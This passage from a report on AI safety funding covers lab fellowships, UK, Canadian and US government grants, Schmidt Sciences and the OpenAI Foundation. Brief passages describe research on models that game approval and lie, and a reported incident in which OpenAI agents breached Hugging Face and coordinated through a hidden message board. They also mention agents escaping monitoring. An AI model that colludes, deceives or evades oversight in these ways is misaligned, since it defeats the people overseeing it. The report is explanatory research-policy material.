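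These fellows were asked to "evaluate, improve, and apply Claude's capabilities" in their own field. The company gave the example of a materials scientist who notices that Claude reasons badly about phase stability, meaning which form of a material persists under given conditions, and builds a pipeline that generates prediction tasks to correct the weakness. The main purpose is to improve the product, though some of this work could also help safety, since fellows also look for subjects in which Claude is confidently wrong.

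Business Today reports that, according to Anthropic, the datasets and evaluations from the first group of more than 20 STEM fellows now inform how the company trains and tests Claude. This matches Anthropic's advertisement, in which the company asked fellows to create data and techniques "that target capability gaps".

For January 2027 the company added Conceptual Reasoning Fellows, who come from philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law. They will write tests and training environments for questions without a single checkable answer, such as the costs and benefits of a regulation. Both groups will receive between $100,000 and $167,000 for a term of just under four months, as NDTV's *Anthropic Opens 2 Fellowships Across Science, Engineering, Policy And Law* also reports.

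A safety fellow receives about $65,000 for roughly the same number of weeks, so Anthropic will pay these experts one and a half to two and a half times as much. Seniority explains part of the gap, since STEM applicants for 2027 need a doctorate and several years of experience, while a safety fellow may have neither. Still, the two rates roughly indicate what the company will pay for expert help with Claude itself, and a safety nonprofit that wants to hire the same economist or physicist will have to compete with them.

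### OpenAI's Safety Fellowship

OpenAI (2026) announced its own pilot, the Safety Fellowship, on 6 April. It runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 and is open to outside researchers, engineers and practitioners. Its priorities include safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, the oversight of AI agents, privacy-preserving safety methods and severe misuse. The company invited social scientists as well as computer scientists to apply.

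Much of the arrangement resembles Anthropic's. Fellows receive a stipend, computing support and a mentor from the company, and they must produce a substantial piece of work by the end, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models). They can work remotely or at Constellation in Berkeley, and applicants send questions to a Constellation address. Two competing companies thus rely on Constellation to help run their safety fellowships, which is a weakness given what happened to the AI Safety Fund when the Meridian Institute closed.

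OpenAI gives fellows API credits but no access to its internal systems. They can query a model many thousands of times, as a customer would, but cannot inspect how the company trained it or check whether an unreleased version behaves worse. This severely limits studies of whether OpenAI can oversee the agents it runs inside the company, though it hardly matters for studies of how users might misuse a public chatbot.

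The timing of the announcement drew some suspicion. The Next Web points out that OpenAI posted it hours after *The New Yorker* published an investigation by Ronan Farrow. In it, Farrow covered the closure of the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams, and reported that OpenAI no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in its tax filings. The timing alone proves little, because OpenAI must have needed time to arrange workspace, mentors and an application process. But whatever OpenAI's reason, a temporary group of outsiders without internal access could not do the work of the closed teams.

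OpenAI was due to notify successful applicants by 25 July, twelve weeks after the application deadline. The first fellows are still at work, so it is too early for results. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI did not present its fellowship as a route to a job, although the stated aims include developing "the next generation of talent".

### Training researchers and hiring them

If Anthropic's figure of 35 percent holds for all 200 fellows, the company has hired about 70 of them, a large number for a field that had perhaps 600 full-time technical posts in 2025. The programme would also be an effective way to recruit. Anthropic spends about $360,000 on stipends and computing for each fellow it hires, including what it spends on those it does not hire, and it gets research from all the fellows.

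Hiring seems to have become a more explicit aim of Anthropic's fellowship. For the pilot, Anthropic looked for people who were excited about doing safety research full-time, including after the fellowship. By 2026 it was also looking for people who "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic". Neither programme guarantees a job, but fellows who hope for one have a reason to avoid displeasing the company.

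Whether this takes researchers away from the rest of the field depends on where the fellows would otherwise have gone. A physicist who had never considered safety work and now does it at Anthropic is a gain for the field and takes nobody from the nonprofits, while an engineer who would have joined Redwood is a loss to Redwood. Suppose that 65 of the 130 fellows whom Anthropic did not hire went to independent groups. Those groups would gain staff overall if fewer than 65 of the 200 fellows would have joined them anyway. Anthropic says only that it has helped "many more" fellows find safety work at other organisations, so nobody outside the company can calculate the net effect accurately.

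Programmes without a corporate sponsor also send people to frontier labs. Constellation runs a five-month fellowship called Astra, and over 80 percent of its first cohort now work full-time on AI safety. Their employers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the evaluation group METR, Redwood and government institutes in Britain and the United States. MATS, which draws mentors from the labs and from nonprofits, reports that 75 percent of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Some of Anthropic's 70 recruits would probably have reached a lab through one of these programmes. Anthropic's own programme differs in that a single employer chooses the fellows, supplies their mentors and then has the first chance to hire them.

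There is a strong argument that researchers do more good inside a lab when their work depends on access to models the company has not released. A safeguard they invent there can also go straight into use, as the jailbreak method did. The argument is much weaker for testing a company's claims about its own models, since an employee cannot be an independent check on the employer. The field needs people for both kinds of work, but a company that pays for training has little reason to train independent testers.

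These fellowships offer almost nothing to an organisation facing a sudden drop in funding. The money goes to individuals, who must work full-time on a project with the company's mentor, so a nonprofit cannot use it to pay its staff and may lose one of them for four months or for good. The fellows also face a loss of income when the stipend ends. Employing the 130 fellows Anthropic did not hire would take nearly $19 million a year at Timaeus's cost per post. Not all of them will want such a job, but those who want to stay independent will need a salary from someone else.

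## Government grants for AI safety research

Government research grants can pay salaries. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has run three grant schemes, of which the Alignment Project is by far the largest. It opened in July 2025 to fund research on how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. AISI leads the project and funds it jointly with other governments, AI companies, foundations and investors.

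### From 800 applications to 60 grants

Applicants had six weeks to submit an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would deliver and 200 on the budget. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five tests for these forms, and failing any one was enough for rejection. A proposal had to be relevant, feasible, original and likely to produce something people could use, and the team had to appear able to deliver it within the budget.

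AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that 101 were shortlisted. AISI's "research sponsors", who also advise applicants, judged the quality of these first applications, with one week scheduled for the work. If they kept to that schedule, they reviewed more than 110 applications a day, slightly faster than OpenAI's reviewers had to work on the Superalignment grants. The haste probably did less harm than at OpenAI, because each main statement was short and the shortlisted teams had a second, longer review.

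Each shortlisted team then worked with a sponsor for three or four weeks on its research plan, budget and theory of change (the argument for how the results would make AI safer). AISI kept sponsors off the final panel because they might have argued for proposals they had helped write. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects in eight countries won grants.

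About 7 percent of applicants succeeded, compared with under 2 percent in OpenAI's call. Only one application in eight reached the shortlist, but six in ten shortlisted teams won a grant. So roughly 700 of the 740 rejections came at the first stage, where the sponsors did the judging. The independent panel had a say on every grant, but it considered only proposals the sponsors had shortlisted. AISI gave rejected applicants no individual feedback, though feedback would have helped them apply elsewhere.

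### Two of the funded projects

AISI wanted to bring in people from outside the field, and the winning projects draw on mathematics, economics and cognitive science as well as computer science.

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is using its grant to develop a system called Scientist AI. Language models learn from web text in which facts and opinions look much alike, so one part of the system tracks where each text came from and how much to trust it. The model can then learn that somebody made a claim without treating it as true. It should also be less likely to copy bad behaviour from human conversation.

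The system also divides reasoning between a component that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the exchange. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, because a checker with aims of its own might have a reason to approve something false. The design's obvious weak point is that the exchange is useful to a human reader only if the words match what the components are computing. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. AISI says it considers conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, and it does not list the advisory board among the bodies that choose the grants.

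The second project comes from economics. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues work on mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to an outcome the designer wants. For example, in a sealed auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, nobody gains by lying about what the item is worth to them. A related subject, information design, concerns what each participant should know. Both could help with AI systems because owners cannot directly observe their systems' intentions.

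The economists are modelling how a system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and the trade-offs this creates. They are also studying what they call memory design. A developer can make an AI system forget something on purpose, which no employer can do with staff. For example, a tester could erase a model's memory after every trial so that it never learned to recognise the tests. This kind of theory may take years to affect a product, and a company with a release schedule has little reason to pay for it.

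### The terms of a grant

Universities, nonprofits and companies in any country could apply. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the lead researcher needed an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole grant period. This kept most doctoral students from leading a project, though they could work on one. AISI was willing to match independent researchers with an organisation that would hold the money.

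Some of the private backers offered to buy shares in companies, while universities and nonprofits would typically receive grants.

The grants cover all eligible costs, including salaries and a share of rent and administration. A university therefore has less reason to object to them than to Thinking Machines Lab's credits, which include no money for overheads. AISI does not pay for lobbying, staff training or equipment meant mainly for use after the project.

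The payment terms are harder on small groups. AISI pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient has reported on agreed milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A group with Timaeus's 2024 budget would need about $84,000 of its own to cover the first month, and more if the reports took time to check. A university can easily cover that, but a nonprofit whose main grant has just ended may not be able to.

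The grants are also short. AISI recommended 6 to 24 months for most projects but only 4 to 6 months for those it paid for directly. It let applicants include recruitment time in their schedules, though few good researchers would leave a permanent job for a post of less than six months. If the lead researcher moves to another university, the agreement ends.

Recipients own any intellectual property they create, but they give the Alignment Project a royalty-free, worldwide licence to use it and to let others use it. Several AI companies could then adopt a new safeguard quickly, without separate negotiations. The licence would also deter a start-up that hoped to sell the safeguard to those companies.

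AISI was less definite about publication. Some applicants worried about restrictions because the project had several funders, and AISI replied that it would decide on these case by case, depending on the source of the money and the type of project. It expected standard reporting rules to apply to most grants, with additional considerations for projects backed by investors. It advised researchers to clarify any requirements with the funder before releasing results. This is looser than Thinking Machines Lab's demand for written approval, but applicants had no general guarantee that they could publish, and AISI said the funding agreement was typically not negotiable.

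### Who paid the £27 million

The project began with just over £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists nine partners besides AISI. Four are public research bodies, two of them Canadian and two British (UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, or ARIA). The other five are Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund.

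Irving (2025), then AISI's chief scientist, wrote in November that about 100 of the applications were very promising and that the project was £13 million to £17 million short of what it needed to fund the proposals AISI wanted to support. By February 2026 the project had raised another £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Microsoft, an Australian government institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy also joined.

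| Source | Amount | Share of £27 million |
|---|---|---|
| AISI and its nine partners at the launch | just over £15 million | 56% |
| OpenAI | £5.6 million | 21% |
| The rest of the money added by February 2026 | about £6.4 million | 24% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100 percent because of rounding. The announcements give no separate amounts for AISI, Anthropic, Microsoft or Schmidt Sciences. If the original partners added nothing later, British public money made up at most 56 percent of the total, and probably much less, because the first £15 million came from companies, foundations and Canada as well as AISI.

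Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits rather than cash. It is unclear from the launch announcement whether the £15 million includes these credits. If it does, recipients had at most about £22 million in cash to share, and Amazon and OpenAI together supplied up to 39 percent of the whole fund. If the credits were additional, the full package was worth up to £32 million. The total may also include some of the investment offered to companies, which a university could not use.

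This might help explain why the project funded only 60 of the roughly 100 promising proposals. Irving's estimate implies that all of them would have cost £28 million to £32 million, or about £300,000 each, and the project then raised £27 million, nearly enough to cover them. The final reviewers may have rejected some proposals on their merits, and budgets may have grown during the weeks with the sponsors. A good part of the £27 million may also have been unavailable for salaries.

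Public statements also describe the sum in different ways. In February, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* described it as now available. In March, the AI minister told Parliament that the consortium was distributing "up to £27m" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* reported that more than £27 million had been awarded to over 60 projects. AISI therefore seems to have committed the full amount, but because it pays in arrears, researchers will receive some of the money long after the award.

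The £27 million is also only partly pooled. Each funder could score applications by its own criteria under the guidance, and the Canadian partners funded projects by Canadian researchers. A good proposal could in principle fail because no funder with money left found it suitable.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts the company's grant at $7.5 million and says the money did not influence the selection process, but only allowed AISI to fund more of the projects that had already passed expert review. The order of events fits this account, since AISI had drawn up its list of promising projects before OpenAI's gift became public. OpenAI also wrote that the field needs ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organization’s roadmap", and the economists' project is a fair example.

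The whole fund was worth about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used, roughly a tenth of what Coefficient committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025.

### The second round

When AISI announced the first 60 grants in February 2026, it said that applications for the next round would open that summer. The government's press release said the same. In March, AISI's *Our priority research areas* still said to expect a summer reopening.

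By August the plan had changed. AISI said on the project's website that applications were closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, but that it expected to offer more academic grants. It gave no dates, topics or amounts for these.

AISI gave no reason for the change either. By then, Irving and several colleagues who had run the first round had left to found Resolution, but linking their departure to the change would be a guess. Resolution's grant from Coefficient is more than four times the size of the entire Alignment Project. Resolution was approaching 30 staff within a couple of months, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*.

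The change hurts two groups of researchers. In 2025, AISI told rejected applicants that they could revise their proposals and apply again in a later round. About 40 teams had reached the shortlist and spent weeks improving their plans with a sponsor, so they had good reason to wait for another round.

The winners may be worse off. In the first round, AISI announced the grants nearly seven months after applications opened. If it opened a similar call in January 2027 and worked at the same speed, a team that began a one-year project in March 2026 would hear the result in August 2027, five months after its money ran out. Recipients can ask for additional funding during a project, but AISI does not guarantee it. A team that had hired someone because it was counting on the promised second round would need another funder by spring.

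### AISI's two smaller schemes

AISI's first grant scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, focused mostly on the institutions that use AI. AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* reports that the scheme drew over 300 applications. More than 150 outside reviewers shortlisted 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI chose 20 winners. Each received up to £200,000, for a total of at most £4 million.

One project, at the University of Nottingham, is designing ways to investigate AI accidents and learn from them, much as other high-risk industries do. Another, involving Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, is about AI in high-hazard environments such as those the regulator already inspects. A third studies how synthetic content could worsen public disorder during a crisis. These are useful questions, but a group that studies deception in language models would have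 found few suitable grants to apply for.

Government and company funding overlapped somewhat. Philip Torr, who leads the Oxford project that won a Superalignment grant, is also one of three leaders of a Systemic Safety project on AI agents that operate computers.

In March 2025 AISI opened the Challenge Fund with £5 million from the UK government. It offered grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for research on AI security, such as protecting models from manipulation and preventing their use in cyber-attacks. If every grant were at the maximum, the fund would pay for 25 projects.

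On paper, the Challenge Fund was much quicker than the Alignment Project. AISI's *Grants* gives a timetable of two to four weeks for the first decision, about two weeks to develop the full proposal with a sponsor, and up to four weeks for the final answer. A group with three months of reserves could therefore have applied and had a reply before it ran out of money, although the fund paid in arrears. AISI also asked for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". A group that already had a grant for the same work would have found it hard to argue this, so the fund was a poor way to add a second supporter to an existing project.

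| UK scheme | Budget | Size of each grant | Applications and awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | at most £4 million awarded | up to £200,000 | over 300 applications, 20 awards |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million | £50,000 to £200,000 | no figures |
| Alignment Project | £27 million, including partners' money | £50,000 to £1 million | over 800 applications, 60 awards |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | no standard size | no figures |

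Each of AISI's schemes has had its own rules, topics and application forms. AISI encouraged people who had failed in the first two to try the Alignment Project, but a researcher who wanted steady support from AISI would still have had to win a different competition each time and adapt the research to fit.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

Britain's largest programme in this area is Safeguarded AI, run by ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research other funders might consider too risky. ARIA gave the programme £59 million, more than twice the Alignment Project's funding. Safeguarded AI originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees.

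Suppose the method is used to let an AI system control part of an electricity grid. People first write a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the grid responds to the controller's actions. They also write a specification, for example that the voltage must stay within certain limits. The AI then produces a controller and a proof certificate, which is an argument that the controller will meet the specification in that world model. Nobody has to trust the AI, because a separate program checks the certificate and would reject a false proof.

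The guarantee covers only what the world model includes. If the model omits the possibility that a storm brings down two power lines at once, the grid could fail even though the proof passed. Much of the programme's early money therefore went to mathematicians and computer scientists who are developing precise languages for describing the world, including its uncertainties. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams at Oxford, York and Edinburgh, two independent researchers and a few small organisations.

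ARIA planned to spend almost a third of the budget on a single award. Its *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) offered £18 million to one organisation to develop the machine-learning side of the programme. ARIA had already paid a handful of teams to prepare full proposals, due by 1 October 2025.

ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. The programme's director explained why in an interview that ARIA (2025) published that November. Frontier models had improved so fast that the director expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without ARIA's help. A dedicated team therefore seemed much less valuable, and the director thought it more likely than not that ARIA would choose no winner. When the director told colleagues this, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the competition immediately.

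Cancelling the award was sensible if the forecast was right, since ARIA could spend the £18 million of public money on something AI companies would not provide anyway. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* confirms that the agency moved the money to other work. However, the teams that had prepared bids lost months of planning for reasons unrelated to the quality of their proposals. The award would also have created an organisation with one dominant funder, much like Resolution, and ARIA could have changed its mind just as quickly later, when the organisation had salaries to pay.

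The programme changed again in 2026, when its director, known as davidad, handed over the leadership. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a shift towards practical applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA now wants large numbers of AI agents to model and verify critical computer systems and the machinery those systems control. It accepts applications for the cybersecurity work on a rolling basis. Less of the remaining money may be open to proposals in pure theory.

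ARIA also lost its chair that September. Matt Clifford had taken a job at Anthropic and intended to keep the ARIA post. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), called this a "clear conflict of interest". Clifford resigned three days later so that the new job would not distract from ARIA's work, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

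### Canada and the United States

Canada takes part in the Alignment Project through its AI safety institute's research programme, which the research organisation CIFAR runs. The programme paid for four of the projects, two by researchers at Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, and two by researchers at the Vector Institute in Toronto. Amii (2026) reports that each of its two projects will receive $165,000 for one year, with an option to extend for a second. If these are Canadian dollars, each grant is worth about £90,000 a year, near the bottom of the Alignment Project's range.

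Bei Jiang, one of the two Amii researchers, studies failures too rare for ordinary testing to catch. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million requests, a tester who tries 10,000 has about a 1 percent chance of seeing one, but a service that handles a million requests a day would produce one daily on average. Jiang plans to estimate such risks in language models from limited data, using statistical methods from other fields that deal with rare events. The other researcher, Linglong Kong, is testing whether continual small corrections can stop a model from drifting into bad behaviour after its release.

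The option of a second year gives these researchers a clearer route to renewal than most Alignment Project applicants could expect, since AISI told applicants only that more money might be available. But all four researchers already had support through Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, a national scheme for established researchers. The grants therefore add safety projects to existing research groups and would not help a small nonprofit that had lost its main funder.

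In 2023, the US National Science Foundation announced Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme for research on making machine-learning systems safe. Coefficient and Good Ventures helped to pay for it, so a professor who won one of these grants could list a government agency as a new funder and still depend partly on Moskovitz's fortune.

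## Foundations built on technology wealth

Moskovitz's money came from Facebook, and other technology fortunes now pay for AI safety research too. Eric Schmidt, who helped fund OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, gives through Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit he founded with Wendy Schmidt. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI and owns a large part of it, is richer on paper than the Gates Foundation. Anthropic's founders and employees may soon have a great deal of money to give.

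### The Science of Trustworthy AI call

In 2026 Schmidt Sciences held an open call for technical research on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of frontier AI systems. It offered two tiers of funding over one to three years, one of up to $1 million and the other of $1 million to $5 million, sometimes more. Proposals were due on 17 May, and Schmidt Sciences said its staff and outside reviewers would decide that summer.

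The larger awards could support a whole organisation. Timaeus's 2024 budget was about $1 million a year, so a $3 million award would have paid for all its work for three years. The Alignment Project offered less money for a shorter time. At Timaeus's cost per staff position, a $1 million award spread over three years would pay for only about two people. That would help a group with other income but would not be enough to save one that had lost its main funder.

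Schmidt Sciences was most interested in ambitious projects that might change what the field believes is possible. It preferred collaborations between several research groups, and for larger awards it gave priority to projects that were clearly the lead researcher's main work. That priority probably favors small nonprofits, whose leaders often work on one project, over professors with a dozen. But a nonprofit seeking money to continue sound, unspectacular research would have a weaker application than one proposing something new.

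Universities, national laboratories and nonprofits in any country could apply. Schmidt Sciences limits overhead to 10 percent, while Thinking Machines Lab pays none. Many universities normally charge several times the 10 percent limit.

Researchers could also ask for computing funds or time on Schmidt Sciences' own machines. The programme offers help from professional software engineers, which few academic groups can afford, and credits for frontier companies' models. It is unclear whether Schmidt Sciences buys those credits or the companies donate them. Either way, a researcher who uses them depends on the company to keep the account open.

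Schmidt Sciences also runs the AI2050 fellowships, which support individual researchers, and a pilot programme in interpretability. It has contributed to programmes run by others, including the Alignment Project and, according to the Frontier Model Forum, the AI Safety Fund.

### What Schmidt Sciences wants researchers to find out

The call is based on Schmidt Sciences' research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*. One of the agenda's three aims is to explain why models that behave well in training can go wrong elsewhere, and to predict when they will.

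Suppose a company trains a chatbot by rewarding answers that users like. The model might learn to be helpful, or it might learn to win approval. Helpful answers usually please people, so the two goals produce much the same behaviour in training, but they lead to different answers when a user badly wants to hear something false. The agenda uses the term "proxy collapse" for cases where a model has replaced the intended goal with a simpler one that was good enough during training. Schmidt Sciences wants to know whether researchers can find the substitute goal inside the model, and which measurements taken during training would give early warning of it.

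The second aim concerns tests and remedies. A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is supposed to measure, and predictive validity if its results predict what a model does in real use. Many safety tests have not been shown to have either. For example, researchers might build a lie detector from cases in which they told a model to lie. The detector could work perfectly on those cases and still miss a model that lies without being told to. A good test must also keep working after developers start training their models to pass it.

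Schmidt Sciences told applicants that proposals for new tests often fail because they lack a credible argument for validity. This standard is demanding but sensible, since publishing a new benchmark is much easier than showing that a high score is meaningful. The agenda applies a similar standard to remedies, which should change what a model has learned and not just its output.

The agenda's remaining aim is to oversee systems more capable than their supervisors and to address the risks that arise when many AI agents interact. The oversight work continues what OpenAI's Superalignment team wanted to fund in 2023. Researchers have proposed having two models debate in front of a weaker judge, or breaking a hard problem into pieces that a person can check. According to the agenda, most research on these ideas has been theoretical, but models are now capable enough for real experiments. Schmidt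 Sciences considered grouping the winning projects so they would progress faster.

The second half has become more urgent since the call closed. According to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), the OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face in July coordinated through a hidden message board. Testing each agent alone might not have revealed that behaviour. The agenda covers when agents learn to collude against their overseers and how to design tests that would detect it.

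Other funders' programmes also cover several of these questions, including the rare failures that Bei Jiang studies with Canadian money and the oversight methods that OpenAI named in its own funding call. This overlap makes Schmidt Sciences more useful as a second funder, because a group that loses one grant can apply for another without changing its subject. Policy researchers gain much less, since the Schmidt programme pays for technical work.

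### The OpenAI Foundation's fortune

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a company in 2019. When it reorganised in October 2025, the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and received ordinary shares in the company. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the stake at 26 percent and its value at about $130 billion.

The foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The number of shares increases with the price, which gives the foundation an unusually strong financial interest in OpenAI growing very large.

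The foundation's stake in OpenAI is worth much more than it was in 2025. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion and another $15 billion in November at $1.25 trillion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. If the new shares from those two rounds diluted the foundation in the same proportion as other shareholders, it now owns about 22 percent of the company, worth roughly $275 billion.

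Little of the OpenAI Foundation's $130 billion is cash. To raise money, the foundation can sell shares, borrow against them or wait for OpenAI to list on a stock exchange, which investors expect in 2027. *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026), in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, explains that the foundation has no minimum annual payout because it is legally a public charity. An American private foundation must generally pay out about 5 percent of its assets each year, which would be $6.5 billion for a foundation of this size. *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, by the legal scholar Ellen Aprill, also concludes that it still qualifies as a public charity.

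The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, with no deadline, for health and AI resilience, its term for preparing society for the risks of AI. In March 2026 it promised to grant $1 billion over the following year, a large increase for a nonprofit whose annual spending had fallen from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, as WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports. But $1 billion is less than 1 percent of what the foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth in October 2025, and at that pace it would take 25 years to grant the full $25 billion.

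The foundation has a financial reason to give slowly. By the estimate above, its stake has more than doubled in about a year, so shares sold at the start would have paid for less than half as much research as the same shares sold now. This reason is weaker for safety than for medicine, because research on controlling advanced AI is most valuable before such systems exist, and a much larger endowment in 2035 might come too late.

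### The AI resilience grants

By early October the foundation had announced or begun preparing about $655 million in new spending since March.

| Programme | Announced in 2026 | Amount | What the foundation had disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences, starting with Alzheimer's disease | April | $100 million | purpose and amount |
| Jobs and the economy | May | $250 million | first projects due later in the year |
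| AI resilience | June | over $130 million | four subject areas, no recipients |
| Public health data | September | over $125 million | examples of the projects |
| Community nonprofits | October | $50 million | all 163 recipients |

The foundation funds AI safety through its AI resilience programme. In June, Wojciech Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants and would soon publish them. The programme covers defences against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity for important institutions that cannot afford it, AI's effects on young people, and the safety of AI models.

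For model safety, Zaremba wants independent institutions that evaluate models, public infrastructure for checking that companies deploy them safely, and more alignment research. This would suit groups such as Redwood and METR very well. Zaremba compares these institutions to Underwriters Laboratories, the independent body that tested electrical products after electricity began burning down buildings. The comparison is a good one, but a testing laboratory is useful to the public because it can refuse to approve a product. The programme still lacks that power, because a grant cannot give an evaluator the authority to refuse a frontier lab's model.

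At the start of October the OpenAI Foundation was still presenting Zaremba's June essay as the latest news from this programme. It had given more detail about its other work. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) named projects such as OpenADMET, which will create open datasets for predicting how the body absorbs drugs. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists all 163 local charities in its latest community fund. There was not yet a similar list to show safety researchers what kind of proposal succeeds.

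The foundation may have had ordinary reasons for the delay, since grants for cybersecurity and biosecurity can involve sensitive details and its staff was new. The amount for model safety is also unknown. An equal division of the $130 million would give model safety about $33 million, a little less than the $36.6 million that Coefficient granted to Redwood alone in November 2025, according to TNW. The whole $130 million is less than Resolution's grant.

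Manifund's estimate that the foundation would give $250 million for AI safety in 2026 looks optimistic, because it is almost twice what Zaremba was finalising for all four subjects. The foundation could reach that total with a second large set of grants, or if Manifund counts some of the biosecurity and cybersecurity money as AI safety funding. Nonprofits would be unwise to budget on the $250 million figure until the foundation publishes its grants.

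OpenAI also makes its own gifts, which are easy to mistake for the foundation's. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, the company announced the $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, and Renaissance Philanthropy administers the grant. In late 2025 OpenAI also offered $2 million for research on the harms of AI. Some critics called that programme "grantwashing" because they feared that a small sum would tie researchers to the company while leaving its largest risks unstudied.

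### Who controls the OpenAI Foundation's grants

Zaremba, who runs the AI resilience programme, cofounded OpenAI, and Jeff Arnold, the director of operations, was an early employee there. The foundation began looking for an executive director in March 2026 and had not named one by late June, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). Jacob Trefethen, who leads the life sciences programme, came from outside OpenAI and previously directed more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient.

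The foundation's board overlaps heavily with the company's. At the reorganisation, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were also voting members of the company's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings as an observer.

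OpenAI said that a second director of the OpenAI Foundation would give up voting on the company's board within a year. In September 2026 the foundation instead added a new director, Paul Christiano, who has only an observer's seat at the company. Two foundation directors now have no company vote, as promised. But if nobody else has joined or left, the same seven of the foundation's nine directors still vote on both boards.

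Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, and then worked on testing frontier models for the US government. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Christiano put that risk at roughly 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, but warned that these figures were personal judgements and did not come from a precise model. If the estimates are right, a $25 billion pledge with no timetable is hard to defend, at least for the part meant for safety.

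Christiano brings expertise and a willingness to criticise OpenAI in public, but the appointment's effect on the grants is less certain. Christiano's committee oversees safety and security at the company and can require changes or delays before OpenAI releases a model. Choosing which outside researchers to fund is a separate job, and Christiano has one of nine votes on the full board.

The overlap matters most when a proposal might embarrass the company. If a university group asked the foundation for $2 million to find out how often OpenAI's agents escape its monitoring, seven directors would have a duty to the foundation's mission and also a responsibility for the company's success. Replacing them with outsiders would solve only part of the problem, because an alarming result could still lower the value of the shares that pay for all the foundation's grants.

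OpenAI sees the connection as an advantage. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor (2025), who chairs both boards, presents the arrangement as a way for a nonprofit to keep control of the company while gaining major resources before artificial general intelligence arrives. The foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company, a power that no ordinary grantmaker has over a frontier lab. Using that power well could do more for safety than grants could. However, most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be holding themselves to account.

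When nonprofit health insurers in California became for-profit companies in the 1990s, the state's conversion agreements put their charitable assets into new foundations with their own boards, such as the California Endowment. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that OpenAI had abandoned this model. The attorneys general of California and Delaware nevertheless approved OpenAI's reorganisation, with conditions on its oversight.

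The foundation's record with critics is mixed. PICO California, a network of community groups, belongs to a coalition that campaigns for stricter control of OpenAI's charitable assets. It still won $450,000 from the first community fund, with no limits on its advocacy beyond those in charity law, and said it would keep campaigning. But during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits, including members of the coalition, for their internal communications. Neither example concerns safety research. A grantee could reasonably conclude that taking the money does not require silence, but that criticising the company may bring legal costs a small nonprofit would struggle to pay.

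### Anthropic shares and future donors

Philanthropic money also depends on Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn led the company's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt took part. People behind three of the field's private funders were early investors in a company their grantees study, though their holdings may have changed since.

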